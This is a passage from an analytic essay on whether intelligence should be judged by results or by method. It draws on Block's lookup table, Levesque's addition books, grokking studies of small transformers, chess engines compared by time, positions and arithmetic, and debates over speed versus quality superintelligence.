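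Their own measure also has an exact version of Block's table, the program from Leike and Hutter's theorem that stores AIXI's actions for the early rounds. This program would score higher than any agent anyone knows how to build, without working anything out.

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) require an intelligent machine to hold a compressed representation of the subject it talks about, as well as pass the test. A list of every possible conversation fails because it is far longer than a program that could produce the same replies. Dowe and Hajek therefore accept Block's verdict on the table and, in effect, his conclusion too. They describe the extension as "non-behavioural" in the title of the 1998 version.

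Requiring compression is sensible because a short description has to exploit patterns, and patterns also help with new cases. *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, which Dowe later co-wrote, uses related mathematics to define and measure learning. But a list of random telephone numbers has no pattern, so looking numbers up is the best anyone can do and is no sign of stupidity.

Compression can also serve as a test of results. Mahoney (1999) argues in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing the Turing test. A program that compresses dialogue extremely well must know which sentences are likely to come next, and it could use this knowledge to reply. To rule out stored tables, the score must include the program's length, since otherwise the program could simply contain the text. Legg and Hutter object that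 a young child knows a great deal about the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopaedia.

### A table too big for the universe

Block estimated that an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Drew McDermott later calculated that a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸. Block replied that the table only had to be logically possible. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the whole table could fit in a space the size of a head.

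Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that the table is logically possible but argues that a real test would expose it. A machine could easily store replies to the questions a judge actually asks. It needs an enormous table only because the judge might have asked others. Shieber therefore has to infer a general capacity from a sample of conversations. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier keeps asking random questions until the chance of being fooled is negligible. If a machine can reply sensibly to only half of all possible sequences of remarks, the chance that it does well on three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen sequences is about 1 in 10²⁷.

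Shieber then works out how long each conversation must be to rule out a complete table. He sets a generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits, or roughly 2⁶⁷⁰, on the storage capacity of the universe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁶⁷⁰ plausible texts of 670 characters, or 140 words. People speak 140 words in less than a minute. A machine that passes many random tests of this length can't be relying on a complete table, because the table wouldn't fit in the universe. Even if the limit were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a conversation of 800 words would be long enough. Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion about divisible matter, because current physics limits the information in a region whatever its matter is made of.

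In our universe, then, good conversation shows that a machine isn't a complete table, so behaviour can reveal something about method. Good conversation doesn't show that such a table would be intelligent if it existed. Shieber says he has rebutted only Block's objection to the test, and hasn't proved that passing is sufficient for intelligence. Block points out that people in a long test get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a machine that only has to match them might pass by combining a smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's.

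### Four ways to add twenty numbers

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who replies to messages in Chinese by following a book, without understanding a word. Levesque answers him in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, but uses addition because it is hard to say what a book of instructions for conversation would look like. In his version, a person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum.

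Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and finds the sum printed at the entry for the last. Levesque agrees with Searle that this isn't adding. But Book A has 10²⁰⁰ entries, so even with his generous figure of 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A shorter book wouldn't help, because one with 10²⁰ of the sums would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the one needed.

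Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that someone who memorises Book B really can add, even if they have never heard of addition. Book D works the same way but takes two columns at a time, and Book C takes all ten.

| Book | Sums stored | Look-ups needed for twenty numbers |
|---|---|---|
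| A | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| C | 10²⁰ | 20, plus the carries |
| D | 10,000 | 300 |
| B | 100 | 600 |

All four books use a table, and the bigger the table, the fewer the steps. Books B, D and C follow the same general procedure, in base 10, base 100 and base ten billion. No table size separates calculating from looking up. Levesque instead distinguishes them by general competence. With perhaps one more page, Book B could handle any list of numbers of any length, whereas each extra ten-digit number would make Book A ten billion times as long. In Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition*, people who don't know how addition works build calculators from a giant table of sums typed in by hand. They can extend such a calculator only by typing in more sums.

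### What remains after a limit on size

Someone who defines intelligence as efficient optimisation can reject Block's table by setting a limit on size, without mentioning method. Books A and B give the same sums, but one stores 10²⁰⁰ of them and the other stores 100. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon similarly thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Daniel Dennett told Block that he would add such a condition to the definition.

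Block answered that anyone who adopts the condition concedes his point, because the condition concerns what goes on inside the machine. He added that if an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it. But if postponing it is enough, some version of his table may qualify.

He is right that the new definition is no longer purely about behaviour. But a storage limit restricts how much a machine stores and does very little to restrict its method, since two machines of the same size can meet the limit with quite different procedures. The ranking of the books also depends on which resource one counts. Book A is the worst of the four by storage but the best by number of look-ups, with 1 against Book B's 600. It is the worst again if preparation counts, because somebody has to work out 10²⁰⁰ sums, almost none of which anyone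 will ever ask for.

An efficiency requirement can't rule out a table that is small enough to build. Levesque thought in 2009 that a table for adding two ten-digit numbers, with 10²⁰ entries, was about the limit of what technology could store. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, think an equivalent of Searle's argument does apply to the narrow task of playing chess endgames. In such cases the table may even use fewer resources than the calculation. Levesque still denies that someone who looks up the sum of two ten-digit numbers can add, because a single look-up doesn't show how to add longer lists. However, the person's results would reveal this difference if a third number were added, so a task distribution with longer lists would capture it.

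The remaining cases are pairs of systems that give the same answers on every task and use about the same resources, but work by different methods. Block's views on such cases are less firm. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. Its storage needn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. In 1981 he thought this machine was "arguably" unintelligent, but Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far. His lower confidence about a machine that doesn't need an ever-growing table suggests that the table's size contributed a good deal to the original intuition. The simulation also differs from the table because it includes something like your brain's own processing.

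### A network that replaces its table with a procedure

Experiments on small neural networks gave a real example of a system that first memorises answers and later finds a procedure. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks received arbitrary symbols instead of digits, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

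The best-known run used modular division, whose complete table has 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues trained the network on half of them and held out the rest. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of the training half right but did no better than chance on the other half. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right as well. Training accuracy was already near its maximum for most of the run, so it didn't reflect this improvement.

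Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found out what such a network was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and they used 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, for training. The finished network treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. A single circle doesn't separate neighbouring answers clearly, so the network uses several circles, which turn at different rates. Its score for each possible answer c to the sum a + b is roughly

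$$\sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where k takes five values, one for each rate. All five waves peak together only when c is the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by removing parts of the network's calculation. When they removed the five waves early in training, the network still got the training pairs right, so it must have memorised them. Later in training, the same removal did more and more damage. A version that kept only the five waves improved on the unseen pairs long before the whole network did. Training went through three stages. The network memorised for about 1,400 passes through the training data, built up the general procedure until about pass 9,400, and then discarded the memorised answers by about pass 14,000. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply only in the last stage. During the second stage, its method was changing but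 its results on both sets of pairs showed little sign of it, so looking inside the network gave earlier notice of the improvement than its results did.

The change depends on a limit much like the one on Levesque's books. During training, a penalty called weight decay pushes the numbers that make up the network, its weights, towards zero. In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues argue that memorising needs larger weights for every extra pair, while the general procedure needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. Above some critical number of pairs, the general procedure needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. To test this, they took a network that had already learned the general procedure and trained it further on fewer pairs than the critical number. As they had predicted, it went back to memorising,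 and its accuracy on unseen pairs fell.

Even networks that generalise perfectly can differ in method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports two different procedures for modular addition in networks with slightly different designs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract procedure. As with the taxi drivers, whether these networks share a method depends on how much detail one includes in describing it. Few people would call either network more intelligent than the other. The difference between memorising and calculating seems more important, largely because it affects how a network answers pairs it has not seen.

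John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained hundreds of language models, some on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised it until they reached this capacity. When there was more text than they could hold, they stored less about each passage and relied more on general patterns.

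Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models also add by a kind of rotation. A language model can combine a calculation with a table. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum. Another works like a small table of single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, rather than the method they had found inside it.

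## Chess programs that reach the same strength by different methods

Many chess programs get similar results by very different methods. Some examine hundreds of millions of positions per second, and one barely looks ahead. Which is most efficient depends on whether one counts positions, time, arithmetic or preparation. The programs' results also diverge when the opponents, the starting position or the rules change, so a broad enough test can detect differences that do not show up in ordinary chess ratings.

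Chess organisations compare players on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected score per game. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.64, and one rated 400 points above has 0.91. Ratings are comparable only within the same pool of players, so a rating of 2300 among computers may not indicate the same strength as 2300 among people.

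### How the players choose a move

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. By IBM's figures, it evaluated 200 million positions per second, or about 36 billion in a three-minute move. Kasparov's search is harder to measure, but Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told reporters that a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat.

Deep Blue used alpha-beta search. The program tries a move, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply, and scores the positions where it stops. It assumes that both sides will choose their best option. If one reply to a move wins the program's queen, and the program has already found a safer move, it can skip the other replies to that move. To score a position, it adds up points for features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, using weights that experts chose and tuned.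 Stockfish, a free program that was among the world's strongest by 2016, worked in much the same way at the time.

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the handmade scoring with a neural network and began with no knowledge of chess except the rules. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero then simulates many continuations, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. It plays the move it explored most. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) suggests that this search suits a neural network because it averages the estimates in each branch, so errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search can pass one badly wrong estimate all the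 way up to the final choice.

The network learned from games that AlphaZero played against itself. Training moved its estimates of each game's result towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the moves that ranked highest in the search. AlphaZero then used the improved network to guide its next search.

In the full evaluation in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, AlphaZero and Stockfish each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost only 6. Its score of 57 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, so the two programs were close in strength.

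Another program plays well without any search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict how Stockfish 16 would evaluate a move. To play, the program uses the network to estimate its winning chances after each legal move (usually about 30) and picks the move with the highest estimate. It does not explicitly calculate the opponent's replies.

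| Player | Positions examined | Hardware during play | Preparation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1997 | Perhaps 100 per move | A human brain | Decades of study and play | World champion |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million per second | 32 processors with custom chess chips | Scoring written and tuned by experts | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Stockfish 8, 2018 match | 60 million per second | 44 processor cores | Scoring written and tuned by experts | 43% against AlphaZero |
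| AlphaZero, 2018 match | 60,000 per second | 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) and 44 cores | 9 hours of training, with 5,000 TPUs playing games | 57% against Stockfish 8 |
| Searchless transformer, 2024 | About 30 moves judged per turn | 1 TPU | 15.3 billion judgements by Stockfish 16, then training on 128 TPUs | 2299 in a tournament of programs |

Ruoss and colleagues' tournament rated several methods on one scale. Stockfish 16 scored 2711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and AlphaZero scored 2470 when limited to 400 simulations per move, far fewer than in its match. Without search, AlphaZero's network scored 1992 by evaluating the position after each legal move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's approach, rose from 2418 without search to 2858 with 400 simulations. Search added more than 400 points to each program's score without changing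 its network. Adding search can be described as a new method, because the programs now consider replies, or as the same evaluation applied to more positions.

### A thousandth of the positions and far more arithmetic

AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. DeepMind drew attention to this with a chart in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), which gives the number of moves searched per decision as hundreds for a human grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for the best conventional programs. The figures for the programs are consistent with about one second of search. The time limit in the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish gave each program more than three minutes per move in a 60-move game, enough for AlphaZero to examine about 12 million positions. That is far fewer than Stockfish could examine in the same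 time, but about 100,000 times as many as the chart gives for a grandmaster.

AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of the thinking time and so searched about 1/10,000 as many positions. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. The two programs must therefore have been equally strong when Stockfish had somewhere between 10 and 30 times as long, even though they used different amounts of time and searched different numbers of positions.

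But AlphaZero did much more work on each position. A 2020 version of its network has 27.6 million parameters and applies most of them separately at each of the board's 64 squares, which takes up to about 1.8 billion multiplications per position. At 60,000 positions per second, that is roughly 100 trillion multiplications per second. If Stockfish's 44 cores ran at 3 billion cycles per second, they had only about 2,200 cycles for each position. Even at four operations per cycle, they did about half a trillion operations per second, so AlphaZero did about 200 times as much arithmetic.

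These estimates are rough, but the gap is large enough to reverse the ranking. AlphaZero would still do about 20 times as much arithmetic as Stockfish with a tenth of its time, and about 7 times as much with a thirtieth.

| Resource counted | AlphaZero's use at equal strength, relative to Stockfish | More efficient program |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Between 1/10 and 1/30 | AlphaZero |
| Positions examined | Between 1/10,000 and 1/30,000 | AlphaZero |
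| Arithmetic during play | Roughly 7 to 20 times as much | Stockfish |

The advantage in time also depends on the machines. Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware it was designed for. Stockfish can't use TPUs or graphics processors, and AlphaZero would be very slow without them. There is no neutral computer for comparing the two, so a ratio of strength to time partly measures how well each program suits the chips that engineers happen to make.

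Even for one program on one chip, time can be misleading. Ruoss and colleagues found that Leela took 117 milliseconds per move without search and 116 with a search of 400 simulations, although the search made it 440 points stronger. The version without search was slow because the researchers ran its network on the legal moves one at a time.

If intelligence is defined as results divided by resources, whether AlphaZero is more intelligent than Stockfish depends on which resource is counted. AlphaZero considers fewer, better-chosen positions, and Silver and colleagues call its selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach". But counting positions favours AlphaZero because it treats Stockfish's brief sum and AlphaZero's pass through a large network as one unit each. Stockfish is ahead when the resource is arithmetic, which is just as legitimate a measure. The natural preference for AlphaZero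 is therefore at least partly about its method, as with Muehlhauser's frugal agent.

### Costs paid before the first move

The comparison so far leaves out the computation used for training. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours to generate games, or about 45,000 TPU-hours. In the 1,000-game match, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and used at most about 13,000 TPU-hours on its moves, assuming games averaged 60 moves. Training therefore took more than three times as much TPU time as the match. Spread over a million games, the same training would add very little to the computation used per game.

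Stockfish 8's developers and their advisers had spent years choosing features, weights and rules for deciding which lines to cut short. If human chess knowledge counts as a resource, AlphaZero was far more efficient, since it needed only the rules of chess. However, there is no obvious way to measure a grandmaster's advice and TPU-hours on the same scale.

The searchless transformer is the clearest example of a program that chooses moves quickly because of earlier computation. It took 57 milliseconds per move on average, against about 1.5 seconds for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. But Stockfish had first evaluated every legal move in the positions from ten million games. These 15.3 billion evaluations would take a single copy about 8,864 days. The transformer saves about 1.5 seconds per move, so it would have to play roughly 520 million moves, or 13 million games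 of 40 moves, to save as much time as the evaluations took. This doesn't include the computation done by the 128 TPUs that trained it. The transformer is also 412 points weaker than that version of Stockfish, so it could expect to score only about 9 per cent against it.

The transformer must have learned general patterns from Stockfish's judgements rather than just storing them, as Block's table stores conversations. Ruoss and colleagues tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles, of which only 1.33 per cent began from a position in the training data. It found the whole solution to 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The transformer can therefore estimate directly some of what Stockfish discovers by searching.

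The strongest programs now combine learned judgement with fast search. Since 2021 Stockfish's developers have trained its scoring network partly on positions that Leela has evaluated. Stockfish 14, the first version trained this way, was at least 400 Elo points stronger than version 7, a leading program of 2016. The network is small and fast enough that Stockfish 18, announced in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Its training process can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. Stockfish 19, released later in 2026, was trained using hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a Leela network and was up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18.

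Stockfish's efficiency now depends partly on work done by Leela, a program of AlphaZero's type. If we count only the work done during a game, Stockfish seems to evaluate positions accurately with little computation. A complete count would also include Leela's evaluations and the games Leela learned from. The same problem arises with human players, since Kasparov learned from books that recorded centuries of other people's games.

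### New opponents, new starting positions and new rules

Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless. If they are right, a wider test would show a difference between Kasparov and Deep Blue that their similar results in 1997 did not.

A program's measured strength can depend on its opponents. On the website Lichess, the searchless transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two pools of players, and people also tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on. But chess masters who studied the games found that in most of its losses to programs, the transformer made a single tactical blunder that its opponent exploited. Because it never checks the replies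 to its moves, it is especially vulnerable to programs that check millions of them.

In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, so memorised openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller transformer, with 9 million parameters, which was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960. Stockfish can work out the consequences of an unfamiliar arrangement by searching, and its developers report that version 18 improved at Chess960 too.

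Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, examined the same weakness in more detail. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's preferred moves, then tested it on positions unlike any in its training. In the strangest positions, White had up to four rooks and fifteen knights against a lone king.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
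|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many rooks and knights against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The transformer had learned much about how pieces move, since nine in ten of its moves were legal even in the strangest positions. It was much worse at choosing good moves. If there were about 70 legal moves, a random choice would be among Stockfish's top ten as often as the transformer's was. The low figure for first choices in Chess960 is weaker evidence of poor play, because many opening moves are about equally good. In complete games of Chess960, Mészáros and colleagues found that the transformer adapted its strategy somewhat but played worse than programs that search.

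Search doesn't help if the goal changes. In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its goal is checkmate. A modified version, Fairy-Stockfish, can play it because programmers added support for such variants. Legg and Hutter's remark is therefore right about a program on its own when its code can't represent the new rules, but if the programmers count as part of the system, the system adapts fairly easily.

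### Retraining AlphaZero for every variant

AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with the same learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits it as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. That generality seems to answer Legg and Hutter, but the copy that plays chess has never learned anything about Go.

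In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues applied the method to nine changes in the rules of chess. For example, one abolished castling, another counted stalemate as a win, and others let pawns move sideways or let players capture their own pieces. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, with the same settings and a million training steps each time. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, helped judge the games.

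The retrained programs used the new rules. When pawns could move sideways, sideways pawn moves made up 11.4 per cent of all moves, and nearly every game contained at least one. Tomašev and colleagues found it hard to measure the programs' strength because these variants had no established players to compare them with. They thought it reasonable to assume that the programs were similarly strong in all the variants, since most of the rule changes were small.

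This experiment shows that AlphaZero's training procedure copes with changed rules. The claim about Kasparov is different, because he wouldn't have to forget chess and start again from random moves. When the grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played a match without castling in December 2019, they could use nearly everything they already knew. The corresponding test for AlphaZero would be to change the rules without retraining the network. AlphaZero would probably still have some ability to play, because its search gets the legal moves from a separate simulator of the rules. It could look ahead correctly under the new rules, but would judge the resulting positions as if the old rules still applied.

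Anyone measuring intelligence only by results must therefore specify what they are testing. If testers allow retraining between variants, AlphaZero does well in all of them. If they don't, its score depends on how much of its earlier training still applies. Genewein and colleagues' warning about AIXI applies here too, since testers should compare finished players only with each other, and likewise for learning procedures. To test learning, they must also decide how much practice to allow, which is the central resource in Chollet's definition.

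The chess variants support the results view's reply that a wide enough task distribution will reveal differences in method. A rating in ordinary chess gives these variants no weight, but universal intelligence would include them automatically. Chess without castling, for example, has slightly simpler rules than ordinary chess, so it would probably carry at least as much weight on most reference machines.

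A low score can still have different causes. Stockfish fails at Horde because its code contains the wrong goal, and the transformer does badly with fifteen knights because its training data contained nothing similar. A programmer could fix Stockfish by rewriting the goal, but the transformer would need new training data or a search. This difference doesn't matter for ranking the programs, but predicting which variant will defeat them next requires knowing how they choose their moves.

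## A mind that differs only in speed

Chess programs differ in method, hardware and training, so it is hard to tell which difference makes one better than another. A thought experiment can change speed alone. Suppose a computer runs an exact copy of a person's mind a thousand times faster than the original. The copy uses the same method but gets through a year of thinking in under nine hours. People disagree about whether the copy would be more intelligent or only quicker, and about whether any superhuman mind could be more than a quick human one. The theory of algorithms offers a partial test, because a better method can beat any fixed gain in speed once a problem is large enough, though it is doubtful that this makes the better method different in kind.

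### The same thoughts in a thousandth of the time

The measures in earlier sections give different results for the copy. Universal intelligence gives it the same score as the original, because Legg and Hutter's environments do not change until the agent acts. Its optimisation power may be higher if there is a deadline. In a one-hour exam, for instance, the copy has the equivalent of 1,000 hours. If intelligence is results divided by resources, the copy is a thousand times as intelligent as the original when the resource is time, and equally intelligent when it is computation.

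In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of simulated people. If the computer speeds up both them and their virtual surroundings, they notice no change unless they can see the outside world, where people would appear "slower (but not dumber)".

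Speed matters only if the agent and its environment run at different rates. When the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. When the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but has to wait longer for the next. A chemist sped up about a thousand times would wait almost three years, by her own sense of time, for a reaction that takes a day. She could plan her next experiment carefully while she waited, but she couldn't use the result until the reaction finished. Hutter thinks the extra thought should lead to better decisions, though perhaps only up to a limit set by the information available.

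The method must also be able to use the extra time. Many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run, but Hutter notes that in realistic learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible answer. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and two perfect players can differ only in speed. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Hutter similarly says humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, although he can't pinpoint why.

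Hutter also sees a problem with dismissing speed. If a faster chip doesn't make an agent more intelligent, perhaps a more efficient program for computing the same answers doesn't either, since both produce the same behaviour sooner. Someone who thinks the program adds intelligence but the chip doesn't needs a way to distinguish the two.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves when it gains more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it needn't be faster or better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom illustrates the third kind by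 comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

*Superintelligence 5*, the notes of a reading group on the book, compares making one person faster with adding more people. Someone who worked at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind can do a group's work by doing the parts one after another, whereas a group can't shorten a single chain of reasoning by dividing it among its members.

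More thinking of either kind may not bring proportionally more results. One member of the reading group estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another thought the easy discoveries had come first. A physicist in the group had seen this with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The early experiments were fairly simple, but each later one had to be harder than the last. If this is the main reason for the decline, a physicist who thought a thousand times faster would make far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries.

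Bostrom says the three forms differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at. But he thinks their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually create the others. For example, a fast enough team of ordinary engineers might design a mind of higher quality. We can therefore learn little about how a mind thinks now from its indirect reach.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

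The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could understand things that people in principle cannot. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper did for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of computing could supply, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world has no explanation, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

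Deutsch thinks human brains are universal computers, which can run any program if they have enough time and memory. He also thinks people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained, and he guesses that any true AI would be one too. If he is right, the sped-up copy could understand things sooner than we do, but it could never understand anything that we couldn't.

A mind that can perform any computation can't necessarily explain everything. Given endless paper, a small child who had learnt the rules for "and", "or" and "not" could work through any calculation that a computer performs, yet have no idea what it was about. Deutsch distinguishes the two abilities, so he needs a separate reason to believe that people can explain everything.

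Deutsch's remark about the supernatural doesn't provide one. Quantum theory explains part of the world even though chimpanzees can't grasp it. In the same way, the world might have explanations that other minds could grasp but we couldn't. Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all, and that humans gained the whole ability in a single jump. But he admits that there could be further levels, and tentatively assumes there aren't because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

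Thomas (2025) develops Deutsch's view in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*. He thinks any two general intelligences could recreate each other's explanations, much as universal computers can imitate each other, but he doesn't expect them to be equally efficient or reliable in every field. Since he defines intelligence as efficiency in creating explanations, universal explainers could differ enormously in intelligence. Deutsch's claim is also compatible with Bostrom's, because Deutsch is talking about what people could understand in principle and Bostrom about what they can do in practice.

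### Better equipment and a list of eight modes

An argument from early 2026 goes further. On this view, "superintelligence" is a misleading name for "super-equipped intelligence". AI researchers who predict superintelligence point to fast components, large memories and the instant sharing of knowledge between copies. Brain cells, for example, fire one or two hundred times a second, while chips run at billions of cycles a second. According to the argument, these are better equipment for the same kind of thinking, just as a dragster is much faster than a bicycle but both are wheeled vehicles that obey the same physics.

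The argument that no new kind of thinking is possible starts from a definition of intelligence as the capacity to "resolve incoherence under constraint", which roughly means turning incomplete or conflicting information and demands into something stable enough to act on. The next premise is that there are exactly eight modes of doing this. On this view, a mind can become better at using the eight but can never find a ninth, so intelligence has a ceiling.

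The claim that there are eight modes is poorly supported. The author names four operations (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation) and three kinds of constraint (resource, informational and structural). These make twelve combinations, and the explanation of how they become eight is left to a longer paper. The author concedes that the list could be wrong, but says that believers in a ninth mode should describe it. That isn't a fair demand, because the question is whether other minds could think in ways that people can't conceive.

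Even a complete list wouldn't establish the conclusion. Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. In that sense every program needs only one "mode", yet programs range from one that prints a single digit to AlphaZero. The eight modes also seem broad enough to describe a dog searching for a lost scent. If dogs have all eight, the gap between a dog and a physicist comes only from how well each uses them, and another mind could exceed the physicist by as much. If dogs lack some of the modes, minds can differ in kind, and the argument is incomplete without evidence that people have the full set.

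Another part of the argument is that results a mind could never explain to people wouldn't be intelligent at all, since experts can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. Recent mathematics gives this some support. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that computers can multiply large matrices, or grids of numbers, in far fewer steps than anyone had shown before. By the end of the month, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had given a more explicit proof. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) then simplified the original and extended it to other number systems. So mathematicians could follow the model's proof, although they hadn't found it in decades of searching. But finding a result can require abilities that following it doesn't, and "enough time" could mean longer than a lifetime.

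### What fits into a lifetime

With enough time and paper, a person could run any program by hand and get the same answer, only later. So every difference between a person and a program seems to be one of degree.

AlphaZero's network can need about 1.8 billion multiplications for one chess position. Someone who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take about 570 years. In a three-minute move, AlphaZero examines more than ten million positions, so a single move would take this person about six billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. Nobody can play chess like AlphaZero by hand, in the ordinary sense of "can". Believers in differences in kind can therefore argue that a task is impossible in practice if nobody could finish it in a lifetime. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence uses the same standard.

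But by that standard, speed alone could produce a difference in kind. If the copy runs for 80 calendar years, it has 80,000 years to think and could finish projects that no person could. If it ages as fast as it thinks, it dies within a month, having had no more time to think than the original. Its way of thinking is the same in both cases, so the lifetime standard measures how much a difference matters in practice rather than whether two minds think differently.

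### Trying designs out and ruling them out

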